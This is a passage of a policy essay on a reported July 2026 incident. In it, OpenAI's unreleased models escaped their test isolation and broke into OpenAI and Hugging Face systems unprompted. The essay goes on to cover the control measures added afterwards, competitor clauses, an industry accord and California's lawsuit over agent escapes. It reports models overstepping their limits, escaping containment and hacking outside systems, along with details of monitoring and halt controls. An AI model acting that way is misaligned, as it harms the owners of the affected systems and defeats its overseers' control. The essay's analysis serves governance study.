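In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack, and had reduced some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

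OpenAI leads in capability, but there is no good evidence on whether it was the safest developer, so its failure in this episode may or may not count as a leader failure in the sense used here. The sequence of events is still useful. It comes from OpenAI's statements and from EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or reported |
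|---|---|
| July | After the break-in, paused the research use of its most capable models in runs that could execute code or reach the internet |
| 7 August | Decided that its new model, Astra, might have a Critical hacking ability, and began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in part of its training and a hold on its largest planned run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra had reached the Critical level |
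| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and testing of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access |
| 18 November | Described new controls and said it had held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards |
| 30 November | Called for limits shared by all leading developers |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, on models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI now isolates untrusted code more strictly and limits internet access. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that these measures add about 20% to the computing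 used by the monitored work, so with a fixed supply of chips it could do about a sixth less of that work.

OpenAI's monitoring seems to have helped in September, when it detected that a research model had again reached the internet, this time through a configuration error. By November, according to EconoTimes, the company was training its most capable models without live internet access and could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Models and their safeguards also had to pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before release, though OpenAI doesn't claim that escape is impossible.

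The account of the new controls is OpenAI's own, however, and no outsider has published a comparison of the controls before and after July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in the same month as the break-in, though the company disputes this and says the team remains.

Whether OpenAI kept its earlier promise is also debatable. The framework commits it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) points out. Some experts told Fortune in July that the company might already have crossed the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's August statement, the halt was only partial, with some work on Astra continuing under the new controls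 while much of the rest waited. OpenAI could argue that the new controls were the safeguards its framework required.

### Whether anyone has used a clause

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues gave no example of a developer using a competitor clause. OpenAI has promised to announce any change it makes under its clause. It reported none in its August 2026 statement, and every change it described there made its controls stricter. OpenAI might have had an excuse to relax them, because several powerful Chinese models whose safeguards users could remove were already available, but it is unclear whether any of those models met the clause's conditions. Google DeepMind's clause doesn't require an announcement, so the company could relax its security without outsiders noticing.

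However, this is a weak test of the clauses. OpenAI mainly tightened the controls that keep its own models from escaping. A rival's careless containment gives it no reason to relax those controls, because an escaped model can damage OpenAI's own systems, as happened in July. Developers have more incentive to use the clauses to weaken safeguards against criminal use, which mostly protect people outside the company and which a competitor may not have. Testing whether a clause lowered standards would require measuring how often successive OpenAI models refused harmful requests before and after a rival released an equally capable model with weaker protections.

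### Whether rivals tightened their standards too

Companies in other industries seemed to improve their internal controls after a peer suffered a breach, and there are some signs that AI developers are responding similarly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon supported the idea, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

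The most concrete joint step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September. Gan describes it as a commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much by speeding up, but the audits could lower risk by improving safety work.

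It is hard to say how much of this the break-in caused. The leading developers' models were getting better at hacking at about the same time, which gave each developer its own reason to tighten controls, and there was no unaffected developer to compare them with. The law was changing too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets new requirements in California and the European Union. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 cases in which its AI agents had escaped from testing environments, EconoTimes reports. The state wants a court to order safeguards, so courts and regulators may require some of the new controls to stay in place.

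OpenAI argues that companies can't maintain strict standards alone. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but the claim is difficult to check without knowing what its rivals gained.

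The proposal would measure progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gave each correct next word a one-in-eight chance would score 8. Two companies' scores are comparable only if both use the same text and divide it up in the same way. Perplexity is also a poor guide to whether a model will break out of a test, which is the problem OpenAI had in July. Altman and Brockman suggest basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to that problem.

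The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen to one that didn't. Without a checker, companies would again have to guess at each other's safeguards. All six signatories of the accord are also American, so a Chinese developer could release a powerful model without comparable safeguards even if every signatory complied. OpenAI's clause would then let the company consider lowering its own safeguards.
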